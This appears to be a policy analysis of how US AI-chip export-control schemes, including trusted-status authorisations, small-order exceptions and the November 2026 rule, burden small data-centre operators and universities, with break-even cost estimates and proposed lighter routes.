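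A licence with no application fee can still carry large costs that trusted status would not. The route for H200-class chips to China is an extreme case. According to *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (The Computer & Internet Lawyer, 2026), a chip brought into the United States for the required laboratory test would presumably bear a 25 per cent tariff. On a chip with a customs value of $30,000, that is $7,500, more than twice the yearly compliance cost per chip for a 1,000-chip operator with an *F* of $3 million. Data Center VEU is closed to China, so the tariff does not affect a Chinese buyer's choice between the two routes.

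### When trusted status pays for itself

Trusted status saves money in a given year if its cost is lower than what the operator and its suppliers would have spent on licences and waiting:

*F* + *v* × *n* < *L* × *a* + *m* × *d* × *w*

*L* is the number of licence applications avoided, and *a* is the cost of each application. *m* is the number of chips bought that year, *d* is how many days late each chip would have been, and *w* is the cost of one chip arriving one day late.

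Suppose an operator replaces a fifth of its chips every year and would otherwise need four licences, at $10,000 each in staff and legal time. Suppose also that a late chip costs $10 a day, because the operator is paying for an empty hall and idle power connections. That is about a third of what the chip would earn at $2 an hour if customers rented it 70 per cent of the time. With *v* at $20, trusted status starts to pay at these sizes:

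| Wait avoided | *F* = $313,000 | *F* = $781,000 | *F* = $3 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 days | 4,900 chips | 13,200 chips | 52,900 chips |
| 60 days | 2,700 chips | 7,400 chips | 29,600 chips |
| 180 days | 800 chips | 2,200 chips | 8,700 chips |

Most small operators fall below these sizes. An operator with 1,000 chips would gain from trusted status only in the table's case with the lowest fixed cost and a six-month wait, while a company with 100,000 chips would gain in every case.

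The break-even size depends more on the assumptions about delay than on those about paperwork. Even if each application cost $50,000 instead of $10,000, four would cost only $200,000 a year. But lengthening the wait from 60 to 180 days cuts the break-even size by about 70 per cent. BIS could therefore make trusted status less necessary for small buyers by deciding ordinary applications faster, without changing any security standard.

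A new operator gains less than the table suggests. It tends to buy most of its chips at once, and it can't use trusted status for that first order until the government approves its application. If the review takes as long as a licence would, the operator waits just as long for its largest purchase. The savings come only with later orders, which a start-up may not be sure it will place.

The ordinary licence is even more clearly the cheaper option for a university that buys 500 chips every five years. One licence application costs it $10,000, and a 60-day delay costs another $300,000 on the same assumptions. Trusted status would cost at least $1.5 million over five years, based on the bottom of the sourced range. The ordinary licence would still be cheaper if the delay were six months.

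The comparison should include only the costs that trusted status adds. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can attach security conditions to an ordinary licence, and if those conditions would account for half of a $3 million *F* anyway, the break-even size for a 60-day wait falls from 29,600 chips to 14,600. BIS's November 2026 rule also requires data centres to investigate their customers' ownership whether or not they have trusted status. A cloud company that already meets FedRAMP High for its American government customers has paid for much of the work too, at least where its overseas sites follow the same procedures. Such companies are usually large, so large companies may have a lower added cost as well as more chips to spread it over.

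The possibility of refusal can reverse the result. Suppose a 2,000-chip operator expects to earn $2,000 a year from each chip after all its ordinary costs, or $4 million in total. If it believes BIS would refuse its licences one time in five but would approve it as a trusted user, trusted status is worth another $800,000 a year on average. That alone would cover the top of the sourced range. This case is optimistic, though, because whatever made officials doubt the operator's licences would probably also worry the committee that grants trusted status.

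Some operators also have to compete with companies that need neither licences nor trusted status. In the five countries that BIS added in November 2026, American-owned data centres are exempt from the licence requirement, and the exporter or whoever else makes the transfer must do the reporting, according to Morrison Foerster. A Malaysian operator with 1,000 chips would wait for licences or, if trusted status is available to it, pay perhaps $300 to $3,000 a chip each year. Its American-owned competitor pays almost nothing for market access, so the Malaysian company can't simply pass the cost on to its customers.

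## Why small operators and universities struggle even when they can pay

A small operator that can cover every compliance cost could hire guards and book an assessor, but it might still fail to get trusted status because its landlord won't rebuild the server hall or its government won't negotiate with the US government. A well-funded university has a further difficulty, since part of its purpose is to let students and visitors from many countries use its machines.

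### Rented buildings and leased chips

*New BIS License Types* describes National VEU status as being for a data-centre operator that "owns its advanced computing capacity". Start-ups often lease their chips from a finance company because they can't afford to buy the servers outright. The finance company could have applied instead, but it would have been responsible for guards, networks and customer checks that the start-up ran. BIS also wanted any separate operator to hold the status itself. Together, these terms seem to have required the start-up to get an approval that only chip owners could apply for.

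With more money the start-up could buy the chips, but it would probably still rent the space. The ban on windows in server areas and the rules on walls and patrols applied to every data centre under the status, whoever owned the building. A tenant with one locked cage in a shared hall can offer to pay for the building work needed to comply, but the landlord may have thirty other tenants who don't want builders in the room, and can refuse. A cloud company that leases the whole building can make the same work a condition of signing the lease.

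*Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) relayed a New York Times report that Speedmatrix had operated NVIDIA chips on behalf of Alibaba at a data centre in Johor run by the Malaysian group YTL. If the report is right, three companies shared control, with YTL controlling physical access, Speedmatrix running the machines and Alibaba using them. The Malaysian government was preparing an advisory for data-centre operators after the United States took action against companies in the country. A landlord can check its tenant against a blacklist, but the lease may not give it the right to ask who the tenant's customers are.

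The case gives BIS a good reason to insist on dealing with whoever controls the chips. It also suggests that divided control is normal in this business, at large sites as well as small ones, so a rule that counts a lease against an applicant will exclude many honest firms. BIS could have let the landlord, the owner of the chips and the operator apply together, each responsible for its own part. Its system of written assurances partly allowed this, but the owner still had to lead.

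### Too few people to check one another

Some compliance duties must be split between two people who are independent of each other. The person who sells computing power shouldn't also decide whether the customer is acceptable, but at a company of 20 the founder often does both. A newly hired compliance officer would report to that founder, who needs the sale to pay the officer's salary. Large companies have the same conflict of interest, but they can put the two people in separate departments under different managers.

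Experienced people are also hard to hire. Few or no data centres ever gained trusted-user status, so hardly anyone has taken one through the process. The lawyers and former officials who know most about it can get steadier work from large companies. A small operator that does hire a specialist may have only three new customers a year for that person to examine, which is too few to keep them in practice.

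Operators would have faced a similar shortage of assessors for the yearly security attestation. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Data Center VEU Authorization Guidelines* (supplement no. 10) allowed only assessors that had already certified a cloud provider at FedRAMP High to do the work. Such firms mainly serve companies that sell to the US government, so a data centre in Nairobi would have had to wait for one willing to travel.

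*Do the AI Diffusion Rules mean India cannot get more than 50,000* (2025), from the Indian public policy centre Takshashila Institution, described meeting FedRAMP High as routine for the large American cloud companies but warned that it might strain smaller Indian operators. It recommended that India help its AI industry invest in compliance. If the problem is a shortage of people, a shared compliance office serving a dozen operators would probably achieve more than a grant to each.

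BIS allowed applicants without a record of meeting security standards to offer a "credible plan" to meet them. This kept the scheme formally open to start-ups, but the standards were those for "large-scale data center operations", and officials would naturally ask who was going to carry out the plan.

Small American companies have objected to lighter duties than these. In 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that US cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers. i2Coalition (2024), an association of mostly small and medium-sized internet infrastructure companies, replied that it had "grave concerns" about the effects. Its members had an interest in opposing the rule, since they would have had to do the checking. But they already ran cloud and hosting services and had US lawyers nearby, so a start-up in Jakarta would find the same checks harder.

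### Getting a government to negotiate

A company based outside the partner countries could hold National status only if its government had an arrangement with the United States. A company cannot buy such an arrangement, and a ministry will make time for a project that promises billions in investment much more readily than for a start-up that wants 800 chips.

The governments known to have raised the matter had a great deal at stake. Switzerland was not among the 18 close partners in the AI Diffusion Rule, and its State Secretariat for Economic Affairs began talks with the US authorities to keep the rule from hindering Swiss research, Swissinfo reported. When the November 2026 rule extended the licence requirement to Singapore, the Singapore government also went to the US authorities to review the details, according to Ang (2026) in *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*. In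 April 2025, Carnegie India (2025) brought Indian and US officials together with companies, lawyers and researchers to develop an agenda on AI infrastructure. A start-up could in principle attend such a meeting, but it would need to know about it and be able to spare someone for the day.

Small companies benefit from talks they took no part in, because an arrangement covers the whole country. A Swiss start-up would have benefited from whatever the ministry obtained for the national supercomputing centre. Small companies are in real trouble in countries where no larger organisation wants the same thing. Even in India, the Takshashila Institution advised the government to put "strategic AI projects" first when seeking National status, which would give an ordinary regional cloud company lower priority.

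BIS required the arrangement for 500 chips as well as for 50,000. In its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the AI developer Anthropic proposed tying this requirement to data centre size. Countries with a high risk of smuggling would have to sign an agreement before hosting data centres with more than 50,000 chips from US companies. The agreement would commit them to aligning their export controls with those of the United States, acting against smuggling and remote access from China, and stopping their companies from working with the Chinese military. Anthropic wanted tighter controls overall, but this proposal would have suited small operators better than the rule did.

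### Reviews that outlast the money

Suppose a start-up raises enough to last 18 months. If it spends six months preparing its application and the governments and the review committee take another nine, it has three months left to install its chips and find customers. Investors who see that timetable may refuse to invest, or may wait for the approval, which the start-up can't pursue without their money.

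Chips can also become outdated while officials review an application, as NVIDIA now releases new data-centre models about once a year. This is less of a problem with trusted status than with an ordinary licence, because applicants list items by export code, and a new model may fall under the same code. But the start-up has still designed its cooling and power for last year's servers, and its first customer may have gone elsewhere to rent newer ones.

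According to Morrison Foerster, an ordinary licence application under the AI Diffusion Rule had to include a purchase order or contract for the actual volume. The buyer therefore had to commit before it knew whether it could receive the chips. A start-up with nowhere else to send them would need a cancellation clause, and a supplier with a long waiting list has little reason to grant one.

Companies without National status would also have competed for a shared national allocation. The law firm Hughes Hubbard & Reed called this a race between importers in the same country, and a company that still had to find a lawyer would have started late.

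Lenders can react to a new rule before BIS has decided any applications. *Sudden chill amid a boom* (Mustaffa, 2026) reported in November that investors and lenders were reassessing the risks of Malaysian data centres, especially those that depended on demand from Chinese companies. The country had attracted RM123.5 billion in data-centre and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026. A global cloud company can keep building with its own cash while banks decide whether to lend, but a small operator may already owe a deposit on its servers.

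### Handing over customers and plans

An operator with four customers reveals most of its business when it lists them for BIS, whereas a cloud company with 50,000 customers reveals little about its strategy. The small operator's "technology control plan" may also describe a product it hasn't announced. US law restricts what officials may release from export applications, so rivals are unlikely to see the file. But a customer may still object to a foreign government knowing what it is working on, and an Indonesian ministry that rents servers from a local company might object strongly.

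The AI Diffusion Rule required National applicants, but not Universal applicants, to list their customers. This gave customers who wanted to stay off a US government list a reason to move from, for example, an Indonesian cloud provider to an American one, an effect that was almost certainly unintended.

Start-ups also had more to report about their investors. The guidelines exempted small stakes held by companies from China and other D:5 countries only if the data-centre company's shares traded mainly on a stock exchange in a partner country. A private start-up would have had to declare even a $5,000 stake held by a company in Shenzhen, and any loan from that company. BIS did not specify whether a stake held through a venture fund counted. Funds often promise their investors confidentiality, so a founder might have been unable to find out who they were.

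The questions are still legitimate, because officials can't judge the risk of remote use without knowing who the customers are. A company with four customers is also easier to check than one with 50,000. BIS could have reduced the harm by asking small applicants to name only customers who use more than a certain amount of computing power and report the rest as totals for each country.

### Universities

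The Swiss National Supercomputing Centre runs Alps, a research machine with 10,752 NVIDIA Grace Hopper chips. The centre's associate director, Maria Grazia Giuffreda, told Swissinfo that it had enough chips for now, but that lasting restrictions might affect an upgrade between 2028 and 2032. If each chip has roughly the TPP of an H100, Alps has about 170 million TPP in total, more than a fifth of what the AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed all Swiss buyers without trusted status combined over three years, excluding small exempt orders.

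National status would have allowed enough hardware, since even its first ceiling was nearly four times the size of Alps, but its duties were harder for a research centre to meet. The vetting plan had to cover everyone with access to the building "or corresponding systems", which on a shared academic cluster means every account holder. If 3,000 people have accounts and each check takes half an hour, vetting them takes 1,500 hours, most of a working year for one person. Many of those accounts belong to students who will leave within two or three years. The strict exclusions applied only to people who could enter the data centre without an escort, so most students would not have faced them.

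The rule on military ties could have caused more trouble. It covered the holder's personnel "in their professional capacities", and the ties it prohibited included "joint activities" as well as research agreements. On a literal reading, a whole university could have lost its status because one professor supervised a doctoral student with a colleague at a Chinese university that works for the military. The holder also had to notify the US government of all cooperative activities with organisations based in D:5 countries, which for a large university might mean hundreds of exchanges and joint papers. Unlike a company with its engineers, a university usually can't order a professor to end a collaboration, and many would say it shouldn't.

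The EAR generally don't apply to technology and software that arise from fundamental research if the researchers intend to publish them. Universities are used to this exclusion, which lets a laboratory work with students from anywhere on results it means to share. But the exclusion doesn't cover hardware, so a cluster remains controlled even if everything its users do on it is public.

American universities have raised a related concern about other security rules. In *Proposed CUI Rules for Federal Contracting* (2025), EDUCAUSE and four other associations told the government that new definitions in a proposed contracting rule might impose "unnecessary and counterproductive" cybersecurity requirements on fundamental research. They also objected to making contractors responsible for identifying sensitive information that an agency had failed to mark. The associations have a stake in the rule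 because they represent the institutions that would do that work, but their objection applies well to a shared cluster, where one export-controlled project could subject every other user to its rules.

**Screening by nationality.** Universities already disagree about how strictly to screen applicants by nationality. In October 2024 ETH Zurich tightened admission to some master's and doctoral programmes in science and technology, citing Swiss laws against foreign espionage. The change affects applicants from several sanctioned countries, Chinese applicants most of all. The neighbouring University of Zurich had adopted nothing comparable, according to The Japan Times (2024). The number of Chinese students at ETH had grown from 271 in 2010 to 1,362 in 2023, and Swissinfo described anxiety among Chinese academics about the screening. Other universities would face the same choice under a chip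 scheme, although ETH did not make its change to obtain chips.

The question in Supplement no. 10 was about past employers, but a busy admissions office might well use nationality as a shortcut, which would be legally risky in many countries. Britain's Equality Act 2010, for example, counts nationality as part of race and covers university admissions. It makes an exception for what British law or ministers require, but not for what a US regulation requires. Even screening by past employer would exclude mostly people from a few countries, so a British university would have to show that this was a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim.

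Privacy law creates a separate problem in the European Union. An organisation there may process personal data to meet a legal obligation, but only if that obligation comes from EU or national law. A public university also can't rely on its "legitimate interests" when it carries out its official tasks. A Portuguese university that had to check 3,000 employment histories for BIS would therefore need some other legal basis, most likely from its own parliament or government. This is a second reason why universities need their governments' help, since a larger compliance budget wouldn't give them that legal basis.

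The November 2026 rules are easier on most European universities, whose suppliers no longer need a licence solely because of location. The limit on remote use does not depend on students' nationality. Universities in Singapore, Brazil and the other three added countries are worse off than before.

### Who commented on the AI Diffusion Rule

The docket for the AI Diffusion Rule showed 67 comments when the comment period closed in mid-May 2025 (Bureau of Industry and Security [BIS], 2025). BIS had announced that same week that it would drop the rule. The commenters included a chip-industry association, a large AI developer and several research organisations. None of these runs a small data centre, though some of their requests would have affected small data centres.

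The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members sell the chips, called the rule "flawed". It argued that such complicated and far-reaching controls would damage the American industry's competitiveness, Export Compliance Daily reported. Its members lose money when anyone can't buy, so they share small buyers' interest in simpler rules, though not necessarily their other interests. In its *Letter to Secretary Lutnick on AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), TechNet, an association of technology companies, asked the Commerce Secretary to keep the rule's flexibility on small purchases and to give BIS enough resources to help companies comply.

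Anthropic strongly supported the rule and wanted BIS to lower the limit for small orders that needed no licence, because smugglers could use them too. That argument could be right even though Anthropic might also benefit from the rule. Anthropic is an American AI developer, and it wrote that a chip shortage was limiting the computing power available to such companies. Restrictions on foreign data centres could leave more chips for them.

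The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Comment on the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Framework* also favoured strong controls, but conceded that overly broad or complex rules could "stifle legitimate commerce". It recommended chips that can verify their location, partly to make enforcement simpler. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, took the opposite side, arguing that American developers need their models to spread worldwide so they can collect data on how people use them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Response to RFC on AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) discussed US export controls on AI in general, including how officials should make and update them and how they bear on catastrophic risks from AI and a possible coordinated pause in dangerous development.

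Smaller buyers made their case mostly outside the docket, and not always accurately. In *U.S. Export Controls on AI Chips Severely Restrict Switzerland’s AI Potential*, the Swiss group CH++ put the national allowance at 16,500 chips a year and calculated that the 20 largest companies would use 60 per cent of it if each took only 500, before start-ups and universities got any. The arithmetic is right, but orders that small would have come under the exemption, so they would not have counted towards the national limit. India Business & Trade's *US drops AI chip export rule, easing pressure on Indian cloud firms* called the repeal a major relief for Indian cloud companies, but described the limit of 50,000 chips as annual when it covered three years. When people who follow a rule closely misread it, the regulator should treat that as evidence that the rule is too complicated for a company without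 a specialist.

Morrison Foerster advised companies to consider raising their concerns about the November 2026 rule, directly or through trade associations, before the comment period closes on 19 January. An association is the realistic choice for a start-up in Johor, but the association's largest members may decide its position.

### Do the schemes entrench large American cloud companies?

Anthropic, which supported the AI Diffusion Rule, wrote that its limits were designed so that AI infrastructure "takes place in America and by American firms". The law firm Steptoe similarly wrote in *The Diffusion Rule Is Retired but AI Remains in Geopolitical Crosshairs* that the rule had "localized cloud access to US-headquartered companies". Steptoe's claim goes too far, because companies from 18 partner countries could get Universal status and companies from most other countries could apply for National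 status. But Universal status, which American companies could get, was certainly the easier of the two.

Some large American companies nevertheless opposed the rule. Ken Glueck, an executive vice president of the cloud company Oracle, called it "wildly overbroad" in his blog post *Export Control Diffusion Confusion* (2025). Oracle's opposition makes it hard to believe that BIS simply wrote what the cloud industry wanted. But the rule could still have harmed competition, since a company may oppose a rule that reduces its sales even if the rule hurts its smaller rivals more. Universal holders would also have faced limits on how much they could build abroad.

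Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* predicted that countries would respond by building computing systems without American chips. If that happened on a large scale, American cloud companies could eventually lose customers because of the rule that had protected them.

The claim about entrenchment combines two separate advantages. Fixed costs and the obstacles above favour large companies, whatever their nationality. The November 2026 exemption favours American companies, even a 20-person Texas firm over a Malaysian conglomerate. Large American cloud companies have both advantages, and the UAE list gives them a third, because all eight American companies on it are large.

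Nobody can yet measure the effect on the market, because BIS never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule and the November rule is only weeks old. The five added countries will provide a fair test over the next two years. If locally owned companies' share of new AI capacity falls in Malaysia but holds steady in the Philippines, where no licence requirement of this kind applies, the exemption is a likely cause. So far, the evidence shows only that these rules favour large American companies, by an unknown amount, in a market those companies already led.

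Defenders of these schemes can accept all this and still argue that an organisation unable to protect thousands of advanced chips shouldn't have them. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* argues that every new deployment abroad adds a route for diversion, and that cloud companies choose sites for cheap power and incentives rather than for US security. A few large sites also take much less work to inspect than many small ones, because the random sample an officer needs hardly grows with the size of the site.

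The reply is persuasive about guards, customer checks and separated duties, because failures there let chips or computing power reach the wrong people. An operator that can't say who its customers are should not get thousands of chips. The reply is much less persuasive about the other obstacles, which have little to do with how well an operator protects its servers. These include whether a ministry has time for a start-up, whether a lender will wait nine months and whether a finance company holds title to the servers. Size isn't a reliable sign of safety either, since the diversion cases that have drawn the most attention, Megaspeed and the Super Micro servers, involved billions of dollars' worth of hardware.

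## Exemptions and lighter routes for small users

Under the AI Diffusion Rule, a start-up or university buying no more than about 1,700 H100s a year would have needed neither trusted status nor a licence, which would have spared it most of these obstacles. Nobody found out how well this allowance worked, but its terms show what a government gives up when it exempts small orders.

### An allowance for small orders

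The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) included an exception called Low Processing Performance, which limited each recipient to 26,900,000 TPP (total processing performance) per calendar year. An H100 has a TPP of 15,800, so the limit covered about 1,700 of them. It also covered 448 GB300 processors, slightly more than six full racks.

The buyer could not be in Macau or a D:5 country, or have its headquarters or ultimate parent there. The paperwork was short:

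- The buyer signed a statement that it would not pass the chips to prohibited users or uses and had not yet reached the year's limit.
- The exporter emailed a copy to BIS within 30 days of shipping.
- The exporter also told BIS before sending any shipment of 3,200,000 TPP, which is about 200 H100s.
- The buyer emailed BIS when it reached the limit.

BIS asked for no security plan, customer list or half-yearly report.

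Deliveries from all sellers counted towards the same limit. BIS defined the recipient as the ultimate parent that owned the chips, so a group with 12 subsidiaries had one allowance. However, leasing companies from the close partner countries could count chips against the allowance of the company that would operate them, so a Japanese leasing firm could have supplied 30 start-ups in Jakarta without using up its own allowance.

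The exception worked as an allowance, so a company did not lose it by growing. A buyer that wanted 2,000 H100s could take 1,700 under the exception and apply for a licence for the other 300. The limit also reset each January, so a university could have ordered 1,700 chips in December and 1,700 more a few weeks later. This suits an institution that buys one cluster every five years.

BIS mainly gave up the chance to review orders before the chips shipped. A buyer could have used up the whole allowance in nine shipments of just under 200 H100s each, without any advance notice to BIS. The signed statement had a blank for the type of goods but not the quantity, so BIS could not have added up a buyer's purchases from the statements alone. The buyer also declared only that it had not yet reached the limit, not that the new order would fit under it. Even an honest dealer could not see what other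 dealers had already sold to the same customer. BIS could have fixed all this by adding a box for the number of chips and a running total that sellers could check.

The exception for small buyers also did not restrict renting. By contrast, buyers using the separate exception for partner countries had to promise not to rent out chips to companies from outside those countries for training the most advanced models. A cluster of 1,700 H100s can perform about 2 × 10²⁵ training operations in a year, twice the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

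The rule also seems to have contained a drafting mistake. BIS opened the exception to every country outside Macau and D:5, but omitted it from another section that listed the only exceptions exporters could use for advanced chips going to most D:1 and D:4 countries. Read literally, the rule excluded buyers in Qatar, Saudi Arabia and Vietnam.

BIS presumably deleted the small-order exception for data-centre chips in November 2026, since Morrison Foerster says BIS kept only the exception for chip manufacturing. A university in Malaysia or Brazil therefore has no such allowance today.

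A small user may still be able to buy less suitable hardware. An older exception, Advanced Computing Authorized, covers powerful chips that their makers neither designed nor marketed for data centres. NVIDIA's RTX 4090 gaming card, for example, has a TPP of about 5,300, above the main threshold of 4,800. A research group can do a lot of useful work with ten of these cards, but they are poor at training large models because they have less memory than data-centre chips and slower connections between them. Buyers in the five added countries should check that the exception still applies to them, because BIS amended that part of the regulations in November.

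### The tiers in the March 2026 draft

The draft that the Commerce Department withdrew in March 2026 would have applied worldwide, including to the 18 close partners. Tom's Hardware's *US gov't preps sweeping export controls for Nvidia, AMD AI hardware*, which relayed a Bloomberg report, described three tiers. Shipments of up to 1,000 GB300s would have gone through a simplified review, with limited exemptions for some. Buyers planning larger installations would have needed clearance from the department before seeking a licence, and might have had to disclose their business activities and admit inspectors. If one company was to run 200,000 GB300s in one country, the host government would have had to negotiate with the United States.

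The table converts these tiers, and the other limits a small operator might have to know, into common units.

| Limit | TPP | H100s | GB300s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advance notice under the small-order exception | 3,200,000 | 200 | 53 |
| Remote access for D:5 customers, November 2026 | 12,000,000 | 760 | 200 |
| Small-order exception, per year | 26,900,000 | 1,700 | 448 |
| Simplified review, March 2026 draft | 60,000,000 | 3,800 | 1,000 |
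| National VEU ceiling for 2027 | 5,064,000,000 | 320,000 | 84,400 |
| Government terms, March 2026 draft | 12,000,000,000 | 760,000 | 200,000 |

The draft's lowest tier had a ceiling more than twice as high as the small-order exception's, but it offered less because buyers would still have had to wait for a simplified review. The draft would have been clearly worse for German companies, because the AI Diffusion Rule let them buy without any limit.

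The middle tier was also so wide that an operator with 1,001 chips would have faced the same kind of clearance as one with 199,999. If the draft applied its thresholds to each shipment, as press accounts suggest, a buyer could have stayed in the lowest tier by ordering 1,000 chips at a time. BIS's earlier exception instead added up deliveries over the whole year.

TPP also exaggerates the difference between the two limits because the GB300's rating comes from its 4-bit speed. On 8-bit work, a GB300 does about 2.5 times as much as an H100, so 1,000 GB300s would replace about 2,500 H100s rather than 3,800.

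The US Commerce Department called the AI Diffusion Rule "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous" in its reply to reports that it was bringing the rule back, according to Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules*. The rule's treatment of small orders probably deserved this description least, but it disappeared with the rest of the rule.

### The exemption for American companies

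Under the exemption now in force, American-owned companies of any size in Malaysia and the other four added countries can receive chips without a licence as long as the supplier files reports. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Secretary of Commerce can add more countries, and each addition would give American-owned companies the same advantage there.

A local Malaysian competitor can apply for licences and wait, or it can change its business. It could build the data hall and let an American company own the chips. The Malaysian company would then earn rent on the building and its power supply, while the American company would earn the income from computing and decide which local start-ups may use the chips. The Malaysian company could also move its headquarters to the United States. A company registered in Delaware but run from Kuala Lumpur would probably not qualify, because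 the test is where the headquarters is, so the founders might have to move too.

BIS gives up a good deal of control here. An American company with 50,000 chips in Johor goes through no security review, and BIS relies on reports that someone else files. If reports are enough for that company, they would seem to be enough for a Malaysian university with 50 chips.

BIS could answer that American courts can order an American parent company to hand over documents and can seize its assets, while a foreign company can ignore a fine. That is a fair reason to treat a trading company in Kuala Lumpur differently from one in Texas. It is a weaker reason to treat a foreign public university differently, because the university cannot close down and reopen under another name and would lose its American research partners if BIS put it on the Entity List.

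BIS could therefore extend the reporting route to local buyers below a modest limit. A limit of 12,000,000 TPP would make some sense, because BIS already lets a data centre provide that much computing power to Chinese companies without a licence. A Malaysian start-up that wants to use 200 GB300s itself surely presents less risk than a Chinese company that rents them.

### Renting chips

A small user can avoid export licensing by renting chips from a company that already has them. BIS's old opinion that rented computing power is not an export still helps most customers, because the November rule "does not, on its face, entirely upend" that opinion, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. For example, a start-up in Penang with no parent in a D:5 country can rent from an American-owned data centre in Johor after answering some questions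 about its owners.

Whether renting is cheaper than owning depends on how busy the chips would be. A $30,000 chip that lasts five years costs $6,000 a year. Assuming power, space and staff add $3,000, owning it costs $9,000 a year. At $2 an hour, the same money would rent a chip for 4,500 hours, or about half the year. A laboratory that needs chips only for a few weeks before each conference would therefore spend less by renting. A university that keeps 500 chips busy 80 per cent of the time would pay about $7 million a year to rent them and $4.5 million to own them, a difference far greater than the cost of an ordinary licence.

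The user also loses some independence. The cloud company can raise its prices or suspend the account, and a hospital may not be allowed to send patient records to a foreign company's servers. National governments that want their own computing capacity will not see an American account as a substitute. The route also adds to the advantage large cloud companies already have.

Renting computing power is probably the safest route for the US government. One operator with a full-time compliance staff can see how much computing power hundreds of small customers use, and can cut them off within minutes. Once BIS has let someone export a chip, recalling it is much harder.

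### Sharing a certified building

A small operator that wants its own chips could put them in a building that someone else has already secured. Ten tenants with 500 chips each could share the guards and analysts. The earlier estimates were $307,000 a year for one guarded entrance and $800,000 a year for an analyst on duty at all hours, so each tenant would pay about $111,000 a year instead of $1.1 million.

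BIS left some room for shared compliance work in the AI Diffusion Rule, under which companies that would own and operate a National VEU site together were to submit a joint application. But BIS had no separate certificate for a building. With such a certificate, an assessor could examine the walls, guards and alarms once, and each tenant would then have to show only that it had checked its own staff, servers and customers.

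However, a secure data centre can still have dishonest tenants. If the press account of the YTL site in Johor is right, the chips stayed in a large company's data centre, and the problem was who was using them. After the United States blacklisted Megaspeed and its six affiliates, Malaysian authorities advised data centres not to host the seven companies, lease space to them or provide them with services, according to CNA's *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (2026).

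A landlord can check seven listed names in five minutes, but this does not catch a company that nobody has listed yet. A certified building would need stricter house rules, such as requiring any tenant that rents out more than 100 chips to one customer to tell the landlord who owns that customer. Some tenants would refuse, because the landlord may run its own cloud business and could approach their customers. An outside auditor could hold the names instead.

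### Lighter standards

BIS applied the same security list to buyers of every size, but it varied some paperwork by the amount of computing power they received. Under the exception for close partner countries, exporters had to send BIS the buyer's certification only if the buyer was receiving 253,000,000 TPP in total, or about 16,000 H100s. Buyers of fewer chips still had to sign the certification. BIS could also vary security duties by the amount of computing power a buyer receives.

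Some of those duties lose importance faster than others as an operator gets smaller, so halving them all would be a mistake. The table sketches what BIS might accept from an operator with 500 chips.

| Duty for a large site | Possible version for 500 chips | What the government gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Guards, plus a patrol or a 15-minute response | The landlord's guards and an alarm | Some protection against organised theft |
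| Yearly FedRAMP High attestation | An existing security certificate and a short export-control check | A test of every control |
| Vetting of everyone with access | Vetting of those who can remove chips or administer servers | Knowledge of people in minor roles |
| Chip count twice a year | The same count | Nothing |
| Ownership checks on customers | The same checks, except for very small customers | Knowledge of very small customers |
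| Protection of advanced unpublished models | The same protection, if the operator holds such a model | Nothing |

BIS can relax the rules on guards because the owner already has good reason to prevent theft. Five hundred H100s are worth about $15 million, and an insurer will ask about locks and alarms. The owner has much less reason to worry about which military benefits from a customer's work, so BIS should keep the customer checks. Even a very small company can manage to count its chips twice a year, since counting 500 chips at two minutes each takes about 17 hours.

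Security requirements scaled to an operator's chips do not work for model weights, because the protection needed depends on the model. A trillion weights at one byte each fit in the memory of 13 H100s, so a tiny operator could hold a model that a foreign intelligence service would very much like to steal.

Many data centres already hold a certificate under ISO 27001, the international standard for managing information security. If a trusted-user scheme accepted this certificate, small operators that hold one would not have to pay for a second assessment of much the same things. FedRAMP's new entry class does something similar.

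An ISO 27001 certificate is less strict than an attestation against the NIST catalogue. The company can leave out controls if it justifies the omission, and it chooses which parts of its business the certificate covers, so a certificate might cover the head office but not the server hall. The certificate also would not show whether the company checks its customers against US lists or destroys scrapped chips. BIS would need to specify the scope and add its own short list of questions, but an auditor already on site could probably go through them in a day.

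### Help from governments

Small operators would also benefit if governments did some of the compliance work once for everybody. On 18 November 2026, the day before the remote-access rule took effect, Malaysia's trade minister was still seeking clarification from Washington. A company with 20 employees is unlikely to know what the rule requires if a ministry doesn't. According to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026), the minister planned to notify 117 approved data-centre projects once the United States had officially communicated its requirements.

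Clear instructions can also help projects raise money. A property consultant in Johor told Mustaffa that projects with "no clear way to comply with US rules" could have trouble raising funds. A lender can charge more interest when a rule is expensive to follow, but it may refuse to lend at all if nobody can explain what the rule requires.

In an October 2025 letter to the Commerce Secretary, US senator Tom Cotton suggested that the United States help Malaysia build a programme to screen foreign investment and identify the ultimate owners of the country's new data-centre companies (Cotton 2025). His purpose was to stop smuggling, but the programme would also help honest small operators. If a government office had already traced a Malaysian reseller to its owners, an operator would not have to obtain a shareholder register from the British Virgin Islands. The programme would cover only companies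 in Malaysia, so an operator there would still have to investigate foreign customers itself.

Public help doesn't weaken control over the chips, but it costs taxpayers money and takes time to set up. An operator would also need to know whether it could rely on the government's answer. If BIS might still penalise a company that trusted a Malaysian ownership register, the company would have to repeat the search itself.

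### Technical checks in place of paperwork

Cotton also proposed faster customs clearance for chips with built-in features meant to prevent diversion. This is one of the few proposals that would give buyers something in return for accepting a technical check. By contrast, the Federal Register notice shows that laboratory tests for chips going to China were required in addition to customer checks.

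Customs clearance helps small buyers only modestly, because most of their delay comes from licensing. It would be better to exempt small orders from licensing if the chips regularly sent proof of their location. The chip maker and whoever ran the servers would bear most of the cost, so a buyer of 50 chips would pay little more per chip than a large company does.

A daily signal from each chip would suit a university very well. The main risk there is that somebody sells the machines, and the signal would reveal that far sooner than an inspection every few years. It could replace both the twice-yearly count and most visits. It would help a small cloud company much less, because the company would still have to check its customers to prevent remote misuse. Some research clusters are kept off the internet for good security reasons and would still need inspections.

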